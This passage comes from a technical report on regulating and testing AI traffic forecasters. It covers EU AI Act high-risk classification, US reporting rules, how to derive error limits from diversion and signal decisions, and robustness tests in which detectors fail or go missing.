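| Software changes the diversion sign | Control system that communicates with road users | Probably high-risk |
| Map marks predicted slowdowns for an operator | Warning of a possible power outage, which the draft leaves out | Probably not high-risk |
| Software dispatches a patrol | Emergency dispatch, under point 5(d) of Annex III | High-risk if the patrol is an emergency first-response service |

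The diversion sign's classification is less certain than that of the signals because none of the Commission's examples covers it. Its purpose is to save time, which favours exclusion. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO, also distinguishes route optimisation from safety-critical control, but it does so for functions inside vehicles. The case for applying the failure route is stronger for a roadside sign, because it can send hundreds of drivers an hour onto a full road.

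Patrol dispatch needs a separate check because point 5(d) doesn't depend on the "safety component" test. A police patrol would probably count as emergency first response, but a contractor who tows broken-down cars might not.

The draft guidelines conflict on forecasts that an operator always accepts. Suppose the software proposes a signal plan every five minutes, 288 times a day, and the operator approves each one within seconds. The platform example suggests that the system is out of scope, because the operator's click triggers the change. But the guidelines also state that human involvement does not affect classification, since it cannot change a system's purpose, and that a provider cannot take a system out of scope by requiring human involvement.

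The second passage fits this case better. A system that produces a ready-to-send signal plan is meant to adjust signals, whether or not a person has to approve the plan. The excluded platform supplies analysis that people combine with other information before deciding. The centre should treat the forecast that its operators always accept as high-risk, and it should log how often operators reject a proposal and how long they take. If they almost never reject one, the approval step is little evidence that the tool is only advisory.

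### Electricity forecasts and the narrow reading

The draft's electricity examples show how it treats indirect harm. In one, a person supervises a system that forecasts grid imbalances over intervals such as 15 minutes. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead operators and market participants, affect grid stability and lead to faults in the electricity supply, but it excludes the system because there is no direct link to the potential harm. By analogy, the Commission's reasoning would also exclude a traffic forecast on an operator's screen, even if errors in the forecast sometimes led to dangerous queues.

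There is a reasonable case for this. Almost any tool in a control room, even a staff rota or a weather forecast, can contribute to an accident through a long enough chain of decisions. If every contribution counted, the high-risk category would cover most of the software in the room. Lawmakers explained the July amendment by saying that the old definition could have extended the category further than the risks justified. Other protections can also keep a bad forecast from causing an injury. A grid has separate safety functions, and a road has cameras, signal monitors and drivers who can see ahead.

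The first counterargument is the wording of Article 6(1b), which applies where failure "would endanger health and safety" and does not contain the word "directly". The article is also binding and later than the draft guidelines. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission itself relies on the effects of failure when classifying products. It treats software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component, despite its efficiency purpose, because failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or explosion. The comparison with traffic prediction is limited, since a gas explosion follows from the fault with no operator in between.

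The Commission's traffic examples are stronger evidence against the narrow reading. The Commission includes the junction control system partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock or obstruct ambulances, and a bad forecast can cause the same harms in the same way. The Act also defines a *serious incident* as one that leads to death or serious harm "directly or indirectly". It would be odd to count indirect harm when reporting incidents but not when deciding which systems need safeguards.

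Another problem is that the narrow reading relies on the other protections being independent, which nobody has to prove for a system outside the high-risk category.

On balance, the narrow reading is defensible when an operator weighs the forecast against cameras and live measurements. It is hard to defend when the operator has little other information, and harder still when software acts on the forecast. A centre that relies on the exclusion should record which failures it considered and which independent protection deals with each one.

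### What Articles 9 to 15 would require

A high-risk forecaster must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) adds that its provider must declare conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system. Providers of traffic systems assess conformity themselves, so the Act does not guarantee an independent review of the evidence.

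| Article | Main duty | At the illustrative centre |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | Keep the hazard table current and fix a limit for each use before testing |
| 10, data | Use relevant, representative data that suit the place of use and are as complete and free of errors as possible | Include local crashes, storms and closures; Californian research data would not be enough |
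| 11, documentation | Record the design, data, tests and risk controls before use | Keep a file for each model version |
| 12, logs | Record events automatically | Store each forecast, its inputs and the action that followed |
| 13, instructions | Tell deployers how accurate the system is and what can reduce its accuracy | State how performance changes during closures or detector failures |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and help them avoid over-reliance | Give operators the time and camera views to reject a proposal |

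Article 15 comes closest to a robustness requirement for forecasters. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life but sets no numerical thresholds.

The provider must declare in the instructions the level of accuracy achieved and the metric used. A network-wide mean absolute error could satisfy the wording of that duty and still hide an error at one detector large enough to trigger a needless diversion. A provider who takes "appropriate" seriously would therefore declare accuracy for the roads and conditions on which each decision depends.

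The *robustness* duty requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within the system and in its surroundings. For a forecaster, these include stuck detectors, missing probe data and traffic unlike the training records. The Act mentions redundancy and backup or fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, so a fallback to fixed signal timings could count towards compliance.

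Article 15 also has a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's possibly biased outputs become its later inputs. The rule applies to systems that continue to learn after release, such as a forecaster that retrains every night on traffic its own diversions have shaped. It does not apply to a forecaster with fixed weights, even though each diversion still alters the next detector readings. The provider would have to address that loop under the general robustness duty.

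The *cybersecurity* duty concerns outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The duty also covers false data injection, although the wording fits one version less clearly. If someone carries a bag of phones slowly along an empty road, the phones report their true speed and the model processes the data correctly. The better reading is that accepting such reports unchecked is itself the vulnerability, although a provider could argue that nobody exploited one in the model.

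Under the July amendments, a high-risk system that meets specified conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This does not cover the article's accuracy or robustness requirements. The system also still needs testing with falsified traffic data, because securely developed software can make a bad forecast from a false report that arrives through a legitimate channel.

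### Dates and missing standards

These duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. They apply to a system already in service by then only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Moving a forecaster from an operator's screen to automatic signal control looks like a significant change. It is less clear whether routine retraining on recent months of data counts as one.

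The Commission does not appear to have finalised its May draft guidelines yet. Its examples page still listed them as a draft in September 2026, and Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. A centre classifying a system now should record which version it used and repeat the classification when the final text appears.

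Technical standards are further behind. A *harmonised standard* is a voluntary European standard. Providers that follow one are presumed compliant once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. It covers how an organisation runs its development work, so it will not specify how many failed detectors a forecaster should tolerate. A cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, had reached public consultation by May 2026, according to Data Protection Report.

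### The US rule on reported traffic conditions

US federal law approaches the matter from the information that drivers and agencies receive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Real-Time System Management Information Program* (2010), at 23 CFR 511, obliges states to run programmes that make traffic and travel conditions available. These must cover the Interstate highways and, in metropolitan areas of more than a million people, other important routes that each state designates. Section 511.309 sets a minimum designed accuracy of 85 percent and a minimum designed availability of 90 percent. It also limits reporting times:

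| Information | Large metropolitan areas | Elsewhere | Time runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks that close or reopen a road or lane | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | The closure or, in metropolitan areas, also the reopening |
| Incidents that block a road or lane | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | Verification of the incident |
| Hazardous weather and related closures | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Observation |
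| Travel times on limited-access roads | 10 minutes | No limit | Completion of the calculation |

The clock for an incident starts only when someone verifies it, so a state can meet every limit in the table and still be slow to discover a stopped vehicle. If a car stops at night between two of the centre's detectors and nobody phones for ten minutes, those ten minutes do not count.

The rule covers conditions that travellers experience, such as closures, hazardous weather and current travel times, but sets no requirements for predicting them. Someone could use a forecaster to calculate a published travel time, and the ten-minute limit would then run from the end of that calculation. But the rule does not set a forecast horizon, give a method for comparing predictions with what happened later, or define "85 percent accurate" for a speed or travel time. States choose the method, and the Federal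 Highway Administration (FHWA) must agree that it provides reasonable checks.

The federal rule also does not require states to test for deliberately falsified data. The Code of Federal Regulations defines accuracy as agreement with a source "assumed to be correct" and validity as falling within a range of acceptable values. A range check would accept both a detector stuck at 60 mph and an attacker's false report of 60 mph. A state may include stronger checks in the method it submits to FHWA.

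According to FHWA's *Real-Time System Management Information Program Fact Sheet*, the rule also does not cover how information is distributed to the public. A state could therefore satisfy the rule with accurate travel times and still post a diversion that congests the alternate route.

Federal AI policy does not fill these gaps. The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) covers AI that the department's staff use on its systems. It expressly excludes systems used or developed by regulated entities and funding recipients, which would include a state highway department that buys a forecaster with federal money. The order's header is dated 26 August 2026, but the effective date is still the placeholder "JULY XX, 2026". State law, a grant agreement or a procurement contract may impose further conditions, so a US centre has to check each one.

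### Traffic data and signal equipment

The EU's traffic-information rule, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670, has applied since 1 January 2025. It requires road authorities and other holders of specified road and traffic data to make the data accessible in standard digital formats through a national access point. The data include closures, roadworks, speeds, queues and travel times.

This could help with slow and incomplete closure data, as in the Skirball Fire. The illustrative centre could add a neighbouring authority's published closures to the list that overrides its forecasts. But the regulation covers access to data and keeping them up to date. It sets no error limit for forecasts made from those data and no test of how a forecaster handles false data.

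Signal equipment has a longer history of safety standards. EN 12675 covers the functional safety of traffic signal controllers, including protection against conflicting greens. EN 50556 covers the design, installation, operation and maintenance of road traffic signal systems. In the United States, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) standard TS 2 specifies controller cabinets and their components, including the malfunction management unit.

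All three are voluntary unless a law, an agency specification or a purchase contract requires them. They support the argument that a forecaster limited to stored plans cannot easily cause conflicting green signals, but they do not show that the chosen plan suits the traffic.

### What binds a forecaster

| Instrument | Legal force | Requirement for a traffic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, with later dates for some existing ones | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without numbers |
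| Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding | None; they interpret which systems are high-risk |
| Harmonised AI standards | Voluntary | None yet published on accuracy or robustness |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/670 | Binding on holders and users of the data it covers | None; it governs access to traffic data |
| 23 CFR 511 | Binding on US states | None; it covers reported conditions |
| US transport department's AI policy | Binding on the department's staff | None for state or local agencies |
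| EN 12675, EN 50556, NEMA TS 2 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | None; they cover signal equipment |

None of these laws or standards sets a maximum forecast error, the number of failed detectors a model must withstand, or the size of falsified input it must resist. An authority has to derive those limits from its own hazards. If it buys the forecaster, it should put the limits and the test for them in the contract, because a supplier that has promised only "appropriate" robustness can later dispute what that meant.

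## Turning hazards into measurable requirements

A requirement for a forecaster should start from a decision that depends on the forecast. TTI, a transport research institute in Texas, similarly advises those measuring road performance to identify the decisions and the alternatives first, then the accuracy they need. For a forecaster, this means determining the point at which the decision changes, how large a forecast error would cross that point, and what the consequences of the mistake would be. All figures for the control centre are again illustrative.

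### From a diversion rule to an allowed error

The centre's sign diverts drivers when the forecaster predicts that the five-mile motorway section will take more than 6 minutes, which means an average speed below 50 mph. If traffic will actually average 53 mph, the trip will take 5.7 minutes and the sign should stay blank. But a speed forecast that is 15 percent too low gives 45 mph, or 6.7 minutes, so the sign diverts drivers unnecessarily. That forecast still satisfies an 85 percent accuracy rule like the US federal one, if "85 percent" means an error of at most 15 percent. The same error can cause a false diversion at any true speed between 50 and 58.8 mph, and traffic at the top of that range is almost free-flowing.

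A 10 percent limit lowers that speed to 55.6 mph, but a true speed close enough to the 50 mph threshold can always be predicted on the wrong side of it. The centre therefore has to decide which mistakes matter. At 53 mph, for example, a diverted driver loses only about 20 seconds if the other road has room.

Suppose a diversion lasts half an hour and 800 vehicles an hour follow it, so it affects 400 drivers. The centre decides to tolerate a mistake that costs up to 400 vehicle-minutes, or one minute for each of them. It counts time lost to a false diversion double, because drivers spend that time on a road with side turnings and crossings, and the centre sent them there. Three rules follow:

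- If the true motorway time is 5.5 minutes or less (54.5 mph or faster), the forecast must not exceed 6 minutes.
- If the true time is 7 minutes or more (42.9 mph or slower), the forecast must exceed 6 minutes.
- Between those times, either decision is acceptable.

The forecast speed can be 4.5 mph too low at the first limit (an error of about 8 percent) and 7.1 mph too high at the second (about 17 percent), so no single percentage would express both limits.

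These rules assume that the alternative road has room for the diverted traffic. In the earlier example it did not, and half an hour of diversion left a queue of 150 vehicles, which even a perfect forecast for the motorway would not have prevented. After the diversion ended, the queue would take another 18 minutes to clear at the road's spare capacity of 500 vehicles an hour. It would average 75 vehicles over the 48 minutes, causing 3,600 vehicle-minutes of delay, nine times what the centre tolerates.

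The diversion rule therefore needs a second condition. The Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management Initiative* recommends knowing at least two of the following about each alternative road: its usable capacity, its current traffic and its spare capacity. The centre's alternative road can carry 1,200 vehicles an hour, so it can take 800 more only if it already carries 400 or fewer. The centre chooses a margin of 50 and diverts traffic only when the predicted flow on that road is below 350. The forecast must therefore not underestimate the flow by more than 50 vehicles an hour.

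### Corridor error and what it still misses

A network-wide MAE cannot enforce any of these limits. If the forecasts for all five motorway detectors are wrong by 30 mph and the other 295 are perfect, the MAE is 5 × 30 ÷ 300 = 0.5 mph. A supplier could truthfully report that figure even if those errors made the sign divert traffic from a clear motorway.

*Corridor error* is the MAE computed only over the road sections that a particular decision depends on. In this example it is 30 mph. Each decision has its own corridor. The diversion sign's corridor covers the five motorway detectors for speed and the alternative road's detectors for flow.

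Corridor error is still an average, so two forecasts with the same corridor error can give different travel times. If traffic is moving at 60 mph and the forecaster wrongly predicts 30 mph at one of the five detectors, the corridor error is 6 mph and the predicted travel time is 6 minutes. If it instead predicts 54 mph at all five, the corridor error is again 6 mph but the predicted time is 5.6 minutes. The centre can use corridor error to compare forecasters, but it should set the pass mark in minutes of travel-time error, with separate limits for overestimates and underestimates.

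How much an error matters also depends on traffic speed. *Data Quality*, a chapter on US traffic data, points out that an error of 10 mph is much greater when traffic is moving at 10 mph than at 60. The I-95 Corridor Coalition, a group of agencies on the US east coast, therefore set separate requirements for purchased probe data in four speed ranges. In each range, the average absolute error had to be below 10 mph and the bias (the average signed error) below 5 mph.

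The Federal Highway Administration's *Methodologies to Measure and Quantify Transportation Management Center Benefits* (2012) reports an average absolute error of 2.8 mph over all speeds, but 5.3 mph below 30 mph and 6.3 mph between 30 and 45 mph. Those two slow ranges made up less than 7 percent of the data. If the error in them had been 40 mph, the overall average would still have been only about 5 mph, well within a 10 mph limit. An error that large would have exceeded the Coalition's separate limits for those ranges.

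The Coalition's rule applied only when more than 500 vehicles an hour were using the road, so it would not have covered a road emptying ahead of a wildfire. It also concerned measured speeds, and forecasts usually have larger errors because traffic changes after the measurement.

Measurement error limits how strict a requirement can be. The 2012 report lists speed errors of 1.2 to 3.3 percent for inductive loops and 8 percent for one roadside video detector. At 50 mph, 8 percent is 4 mph, nearly all of the 4.5 mph error that the centre allows. With detectors like that, the centre could not tell whether the forecaster had met the requirement.

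### The 10 percent figure in the NCHRP guide

An agency looking for an existing error limit will probably find 10 percent, which comes from Tarnoff's *Guide to Benchmarking Operations Performance Measures*, written for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP). According to *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, the guide gives acceptable accuracy ranges for traffic engineering, transport planning, traffic management and traveller information. The common upper bound on error in speed and throughput is 10 percent for both traffic management and planning. The ranges are based on participants' views, pilot tests and a literature review.

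The figure is a reasonable first screen, but it can't replace a derivation. The guide is a 2008 draft, and *Operations Performance Measurement Program*, a US federal web page, describes it as a pilot of performance measures agreed in 2005. The guide covers measures of how well roads performed, not predictions that change a sign. At a true speed of 53 mph, a speed forecast 10 percent too low gives a travel time of 6.3 minutes and still triggers the false diversion.

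*A Sparsity Analysis* turns the 10 percent into a single error limit for a forecaster that predicts flow, speed and occupancy together. For each quantity, it divides 10 percent of the mean by the standard deviation, then averages the three results. On the PEMS04 dataset, the limit is 0.33 standard deviations, which is about 4 percent of the mean speed, 25 percent of the mean flow and 31 percent of the mean occupancy. This limit is too strict for speed and far too loose for flow, which matters most on the alternative road. An agency should keep a separate limit for each quantity.

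### Time, faults and missing detectors

For signal control, the damage depends on how long an error lasts as well as on its size. The centre's motorway exit holds 40 vehicles. Suppose 10 are already waiting, which leaves room for 30, and the signal plan serves exactly the number of arrivals predicted. The queue reaches the motorway when

(vehicles per minute missing from the forecast) × (minutes until the plan changes) = 30

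If the centre needs five minutes to notice the error and another five to change the plan, the forecast can be too low by at most 3 vehicles a minute. An error of 6 a minute would fill the exit in five minutes, before the centre could change the plan, so the separate queue detector on the exit has to handle errors above that limit. *Integrated Corridor Management Initiative* cites research that found signal data must reach the control centre at least once per signal cycle. A cycle often lasts a minute or two, so five-minute updates are too slow to be the only protection.

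The same reasoning gives the time allowed to find a fault that affects the diversion sign. Suppose a detector sticks at a low speed while the motorway is clear. Each diverted driver loses one minute, which the centre counts as two, so the tolerance of 400 is reached after 200 drivers. At 800 drivers an hour, that takes 15 minutes, so the centre must detect the fault and clear the sign within three forecast updates. The centre could also wait for two successive forecasts above 6 minutes before diverting anyone. This would prevent many diversions caused by one-off errors, but it would delay genuine diversions by five minutes and would not prevent those caused by a stuck detector.

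A requirement must also specify the *forecast horizon*, which is how far ahead the prediction looks. A driver who passes the sign finishes the motorway section within about six minutes, so the first two five-minute steps matter most when the sign first changes. If the message normally stays up for half an hour, the next few steps matter too. An average over the full hour can hide poor performance at the start. In *A Sparsity Analysis*, with a tenth of the PEMS04 detectors missing, the models DCRNN and Trafformer had almost the same error averaged over the hour (0.408 and 0.412 standard deviations), but Trafformer's error at the first step was about a quarter higher than DCRNN's.

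A limit on worst-case error must state the conditions it covers, because no forecaster is accurate for every possible input. The centre could specify every case in which one motorway detector sticks at any speed from 0 to 85 mph, then test them all. Requiring only a percentage of forecasts to be accurate is weaker. The centre issues 288 forecasts a day, so a 99 percent requirement would allow nearly three bad ones daily, and they could all come during the same crash. When someone deliberately falsifies data, the worst case matters more than any average.

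The centre requires the travel-time limits to hold when any one of the five motorway detectors is missing. If two or more are missing, the sign must not use the forecast. Requiring 90 percent availability would not be enough, because 30 of the 300 detectors could be out of service, including all five on the motorway. The network-wide breakdown point, the share of missing detectors at which error passes a stated limit, is useful for comparing models but doesn't replace these requirements.

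### Alerts, and the English record on stopped vehicles

Alerts need limits on both missed events and false alarms, and there is a published precedent from England's motorways. Some sections have no permanent hard shoulder, so a car that breaks down may stop in a live lane. National Highways, which runs these roads, uses radar to detect stopped vehicles there. The radar detects events rather than forecasting them, but its operators must also decide which alerts to believe.

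*Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways* (Larkinson, 2023) lists three requirements that National Highways set itself: detect at least 80 percent of stopped vehicles, detect them in under 20 seconds on average, and keep false alerts to 15 percent or less of all alerts. Larkinson heads the Office of Rail and Road, which monitors National Highways.

| Measure | Target | December 2022 report | Three schemes after a software fix | National tests after the fix |
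|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 67.5% nationally; 59.6–79.6% by region | 91–97% | 89% |
| Alerts that were false | At most 15% | 63.8–83.5% by region | 1–10% | 6% |
| Average time to detect | Under 20 seconds | 43–65 seconds in four of five regions | 5.8–9.7 seconds | Target met |

Highways Magazine reported the 2022 results, in *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'*, and the later national results. The results for the three schemes come from ORR. Highways News' *ORR welcomes smart motorway technology improvements* notes that National Highways had also changed how it calculated performance, and that ORR therefore advised caution about the apparently dramatic improvement. A requirement should specify the calculation method as well as the number, and keep it constant.

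National averages also hid local failures, much as a network MAE does. Highways Magazine reports that one in four installations failed a re-test, although ORR had said the company was meeting its targets. The worst installation detected 66 percent of stopped vehicles, and only 47 percent within 20 seconds of stopping. *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* (Ames, 2025) reports that a third of the systems tested the following year fell below the minimum detection rate, while the national figure still passed.

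The 47 percent also shows a weakness in how the targets are worded. A system can detect 80 percent of vehicles, with an average detection time under 20 seconds, yet detect far fewer than 80 percent *within* 20 seconds. The centre should combine the two conditions into one target, 80 percent of stopped vehicles detected within 20 seconds, and apply it to each corridor. It should also state how many test stops are required. A system that detects only 80 percent of stopped vehicles has about a 4 percent chance of detecting all 14 in a test of 14 independent stops, so a perfect score is reasonable evidence that the true rate is higher. If the system misses one, the test needs 22 stops to provide similar evidence.

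In the earlier example, the centre's forecaster caught two of three daily incidents, and nine of its eleven alerts (82 percent) were false. That is close to the English performance in 2022. False alerts in England wasted operators' time. TransportXtra's *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways, ORR finds* reports that they also automatically put obstruction warnings on roadside signs, and that ORR feared operators and drivers would lose confidence and operators could miss real alerts.

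To meet the English targets with three incidents a day, the centre would need to catch an average of 2.4. If at most 15 percent of alerts can be false, it can have only 0.42 false alerts a day, or about three a week. Since the forecaster has 86,400 chances a day to raise one, its false-alarm rate can be no higher than about one in 200,000. The original rate of one in 10,000 was 20 times too high because real incidents are so rare.

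A forecaster that updates every five minutes cannot meet the 20-second target. At 20 vehicles a minute, about 100 vehicles pass a stopped car between updates, compared with about 7 in 20 seconds. The centre should therefore detect stopped vehicles with another system and use the forecast only to place patrols near expected slowdowns.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

An engineer could reasonably object that the centre has replaced one arbitrary number with several. Traffic theory provides no basis for allowing 400 vehicle-minutes of lost time per mistake, or for counting time lost to a false diversion double. The precedents also rest partly on judgement, since National Highways set its own targets and participants' opinions helped produce the NCHRP ranges. An organisation that sets its own limits may also choose ones that its system already meets.

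The reply is that these numbers describe consequences on the road, so people who know nothing about machine learning can challenge them. Residents of the alternative road can argue about how heavily to count a false diversion. They have no comparable way to judge whether an MAE of 3 mph is acceptable. The calculation also shows how much each judgement matters:

| Weight on time lost to a false diversion | Longest true motorway time at which the sign must stay blank | Allowed speed error |
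|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 10 mph |
| 2 | 5.5 minutes | 4.5 mph |
| 4 | 5.75 minutes | 2.2 mph |

The allowed error is very sensitive to the weight, which partly supports the objection. At a weight of 4, the limit is barely larger than the error of a good loop detector, so asking for a better forecaster would be pointless. The centre could raise the trigger to 6.5 minutes, which would increase the allowed error to 6 mph for forecasts that are too slow. But a forecast only 3.3 mph too fast would then miss a real 7-minute delay. The centre could also leave the decision to an operator with a camera.

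Decision costs work less well for injuries. The centre has no reliable rate of injuries per mile of queue, and any exchange rate between a death and an hour of delay would be contentious. For the exit, the centre therefore used a physical limit, the length of road available before the queue reaches the motorway. That limit is easier to defend because it doesn't require weighing injuries against delay. The thresholds still depend partly on judgement, but the centre can record each judgement before testing begins and explain any later change.

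### Requirements for the three uses

The table lists the centre's illustrative requirements. Each row starts with a hazard identified earlier, and the last column explains the choice of number.

| Use | Hazard | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Misdirection: diversion from a clear motorway | Forecast of 6 minutes or less whenever the true time is 5.5 or less | Delay to diverted drivers, counted double |
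| Routing | Misdirection: a fault keeps a false diversion in place | Sign cleared within 15 minutes | 200 drivers use up the tolerated delay |
| Routing | Hidden queue: drivers continue into a jam | Forecast above 6 minutes whenever the true time is 7 or more | Delay to drivers who could have diverted |
| Routing | Hidden queue on the alternative road | Flow forecast at most 50 vehicles an hour too low; no diversion at a predicted 350 or more | Room for 800 diverted vehicles |
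| Routing | Misdirection after detector failures | Travel-time limits hold with any one of five motorway detectors missing; no automatic diversion with two missing | One detector can change the decision |
| Routing | Misdirection towards a closure or fire | Closure list overrides every forecast | An accurate speed forecast does not show that a road is open |
| Signal control | Hidden queue on the motorway exit | Flow forecast at most 3 vehicles a minute too low; plan corrected within 10 minutes; queue detector handles larger errors | Room for 30 more vehicles |
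| Signal control | Blocked emergency vehicle | Forecast shortfall × correction time stays below the free queue space on each ambulance route | Same calculation as for the exit |
| Incident response | Exposed stopped vehicle | A separate system detects at least 80% within 20 seconds on each corridor | English targets, combined into one |
| Incident response | Exposed stopped vehicle: operator dismisses a true alert | At most 15% of alerts false, or about three a week | English target and three incidents a day |

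The table has no row for conflicting greens because the centre's forecaster only selects among stored plans. If the centre later lets software calculate new signal timings, it must add a requirement for that hazard before the software goes live.

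## Testing with failed sensors, noisy data and unusual traffic

The illustrative centre now has limits that its forecaster must meet, including when one of the five motorway detectors is missing. The forecaster's ability to meet them depends on the data it receives when sensors fail, readings are noisy or traffic is unusual. Research datasets contain few days like this, so the centre has to create its own test cases. It can corrupt recorded data in the ways that real detectors do, and it can score the hours of unusual traffic separately.

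### How detectors fail, and how often

Five kinds of fault matter most to a forecaster:

- *Silence*: the detector, its power supply or its communications link stops working, and no reading arrives.
- *False zero*: no reading arrives, but the database records a zero, which looks like an empty or stationary road.
- *Stuck value*: the detector repeats one plausible number.
- *Drift*: the readings move slowly away from the truth, with no single jump to notice.
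- *Correlated outage*: one cause, such as a cut cable, disables several neighbouring detectors at once.

Real records also contain stranger faults. California's transport department, Caltrans, is checking data from PeMS, its archive of detector readings and the source of the PEMS research datasets. The project summary *A Machine Learning Model for Generating Traffic Data on California Highway System* (Caltrans, 2026) sorts the anomalies into five groups: flat lines, spikes, extremely low values, values stuck high, and illogical combinations of measurements. One illogical combination would be 100 vehicles in five minutes with zero occupancy.

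Detector faults already disrupt traffic signals that have no forecaster. According to the Federal Highway Administration's detector handbook, a detector stuck on "vehicle present" extends the green to its maximum regardless of traffic. If the detector stops registering vehicles, technicians commonly set the signal to give that movement its maximum green every cycle, which can raise delay at the junction by 50 percent or more. A forecaster adds a way for the fault to affect other junctions.

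The failure rate varies widely, even within one state. *Health of California's Loop Detector System* (Rajagopal and Varaiya, 2007) found that only 60 percent of the state's 25,000 loops gave reliable data on a typical day in 2005, and that two-thirds of the loops visited under a special maintenance programme showed no improvement. Caltrans (2014) was still missing its target of 70 percent healthy detectors, which it blamed on ageing equipment, construction, copper theft and a maintenance staff that had not grown with the number of devices. Caltrans' *C1 Loop Detector Reader* (2021) puts the share of questionable data from roadside stations at about 30 percent.

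Caltrans' *District 05 Mobility Performance Report* (2025) gives a much better figure, with 3.9 percent of loops nonoperational in its central-coast district. That is only one district, and it did not supply a standard research dataset. The California figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. They suggest that a test range of 0 to 40 percent is realistic, and that an agency should look up its own rate before choosing a forecaster.

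### A test matrix for the centre

The easiest test is to replay recorded days on which the detectors worked. The centre corrupts some of the inputs, runs the forecaster and compares its predictions with the original readings. Because the centre keeps the originals, it knows the true speed even at a detector whose failure it simulated.

All figures in this matrix are illustrative.

| Fault | Detectors affected | Spatial pattern | Duration |
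|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 of the 5 motorway detectors | Each in turn | 5 minutes, 1 hour, 1 week |
| Silence | 2 to 5 of the 5 | Neighbours, as after a power cut | 15 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day |
| False zero | 3, 12, 30 and 90 of 300 (1, 4, 10 and 30%) | Random, then grouped by cabinet and communications line | 1 hour, 1 week |
| Stuck value | 1 of the 5 motorway detectors | Each in turn, at 0, 5, 10 … 85 mph | 15 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day |
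| Drift | 1 detector, then all on the alternative road | One site, then one maintenance batch | 10% over four weeks |
| Random noise | All 300 | Independent at each detector | Continuous, at 1, 3 and 8 mph |
| Late data | All 5 motorway detectors | One communications line | 5, 10 and 15 minutes late |

The durations were chosen because a five-minute fault corrupts a single reading, 15 minutes is the time the centre allows for clearing a false diversion, and an hour-long fault fills the forecaster's entire input window. The stuck-value row has 5 × 18 = 90 cases for each duration. Running the day-long cases over 100 recorded days takes about 2.6 million forecasts, or under four hours at 5 milliseconds each, so there is little reason to test only a sample.

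The model passes a test if its predictions meet the requirement already set for the decision they support, such as the travel-time limits for the diversion sign, rather than a threshold on a general error score.

### What happens when detectors go silent

*A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* is the closest published test to the false-zero row. It compares four designs:

- DCRNN combines a graph network with a recurrent network, which processes the time steps in order.
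- D2STGNN is a graph network whose links can change over time.
- Trafformer is a transformer, a design in which every reading can draw directly on every other.
- Mamba4Traffic is a state-space model, which carries a compressed summary of the past forward from step to step.

The researchers trained each model on complete data. Then, without retraining, they replaced all readings from randomly chosen detectors with zeros for the whole test period. They repeated this with three random selections at each level of loss. The error is the MAE in standard deviations, averaged over speed, flow and occupancy, all 12 forecast steps and all detectors. The breakdown points use limits of 0.33 for PEMS04 and 0.42 for PEMS08, based on the 10 percent guideline.

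| Dataset and model | Error, none missing | 10% missing | 20% missing | 30% missing | Breakdown point | In detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS04, D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 1.347 | 2.177 | about 4% | 12 of 307 |
| PEMS04, Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 0.466 | 0.637 | about 11% | 34 of 307 |
| PEMS04, DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.589 | 0.766 | about 6% | 18 of 307 |
| PEMS04, Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.680 | about 4% | 12 of 307 |
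| PEMS08, D2STGNN | 0.158 | 0.391 | 0.572 | 0.706 | about 11% | 19 of 170 |
| PEMS08, Mamba4Traffic | 0.164 | 0.316 | 0.487 | 0.638 | about 16% | 27 of 170 |
| PEMS08, DCRNN | 0.229 | 0.433 | 0.644 | 0.785 | about 9% | 15 of 170 |
| PEMS08, Trafformer | 0.259 | 0.394 | 0.485 | 0.533 | about 12% | 20 of 170 |

D2STGNN is the most accurate model on complete data, but its error on PEMS04 quadruples when a tenth of the detectors stop reporting. At that level of loss and above, an agency that had chosen it from a standard ranking would have the least accurate of the four models. Even the low failure rate in Caltrans's District 5, 3.9 percent, would disable 12 detectors in a network of 307, which is about the number at which two of the models fail. At 30 percent loss, every model's error on PEMS04 is at least 1.9 times the permitted level.

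A model whose error rises slowly can still break down early. Averaged over losses of up to 35 percent, with small losses weighted most, Trafformer's error on PEMS04 is 1.78 times its starting value, the smallest increase of the four models. It still breaks down at about 4 percent loss because its error starts at 0.229 and needs to rise only 44 percent to cross the limit. Mamba4Traffic's error starts low enough that it can almost double before crossing the limit.

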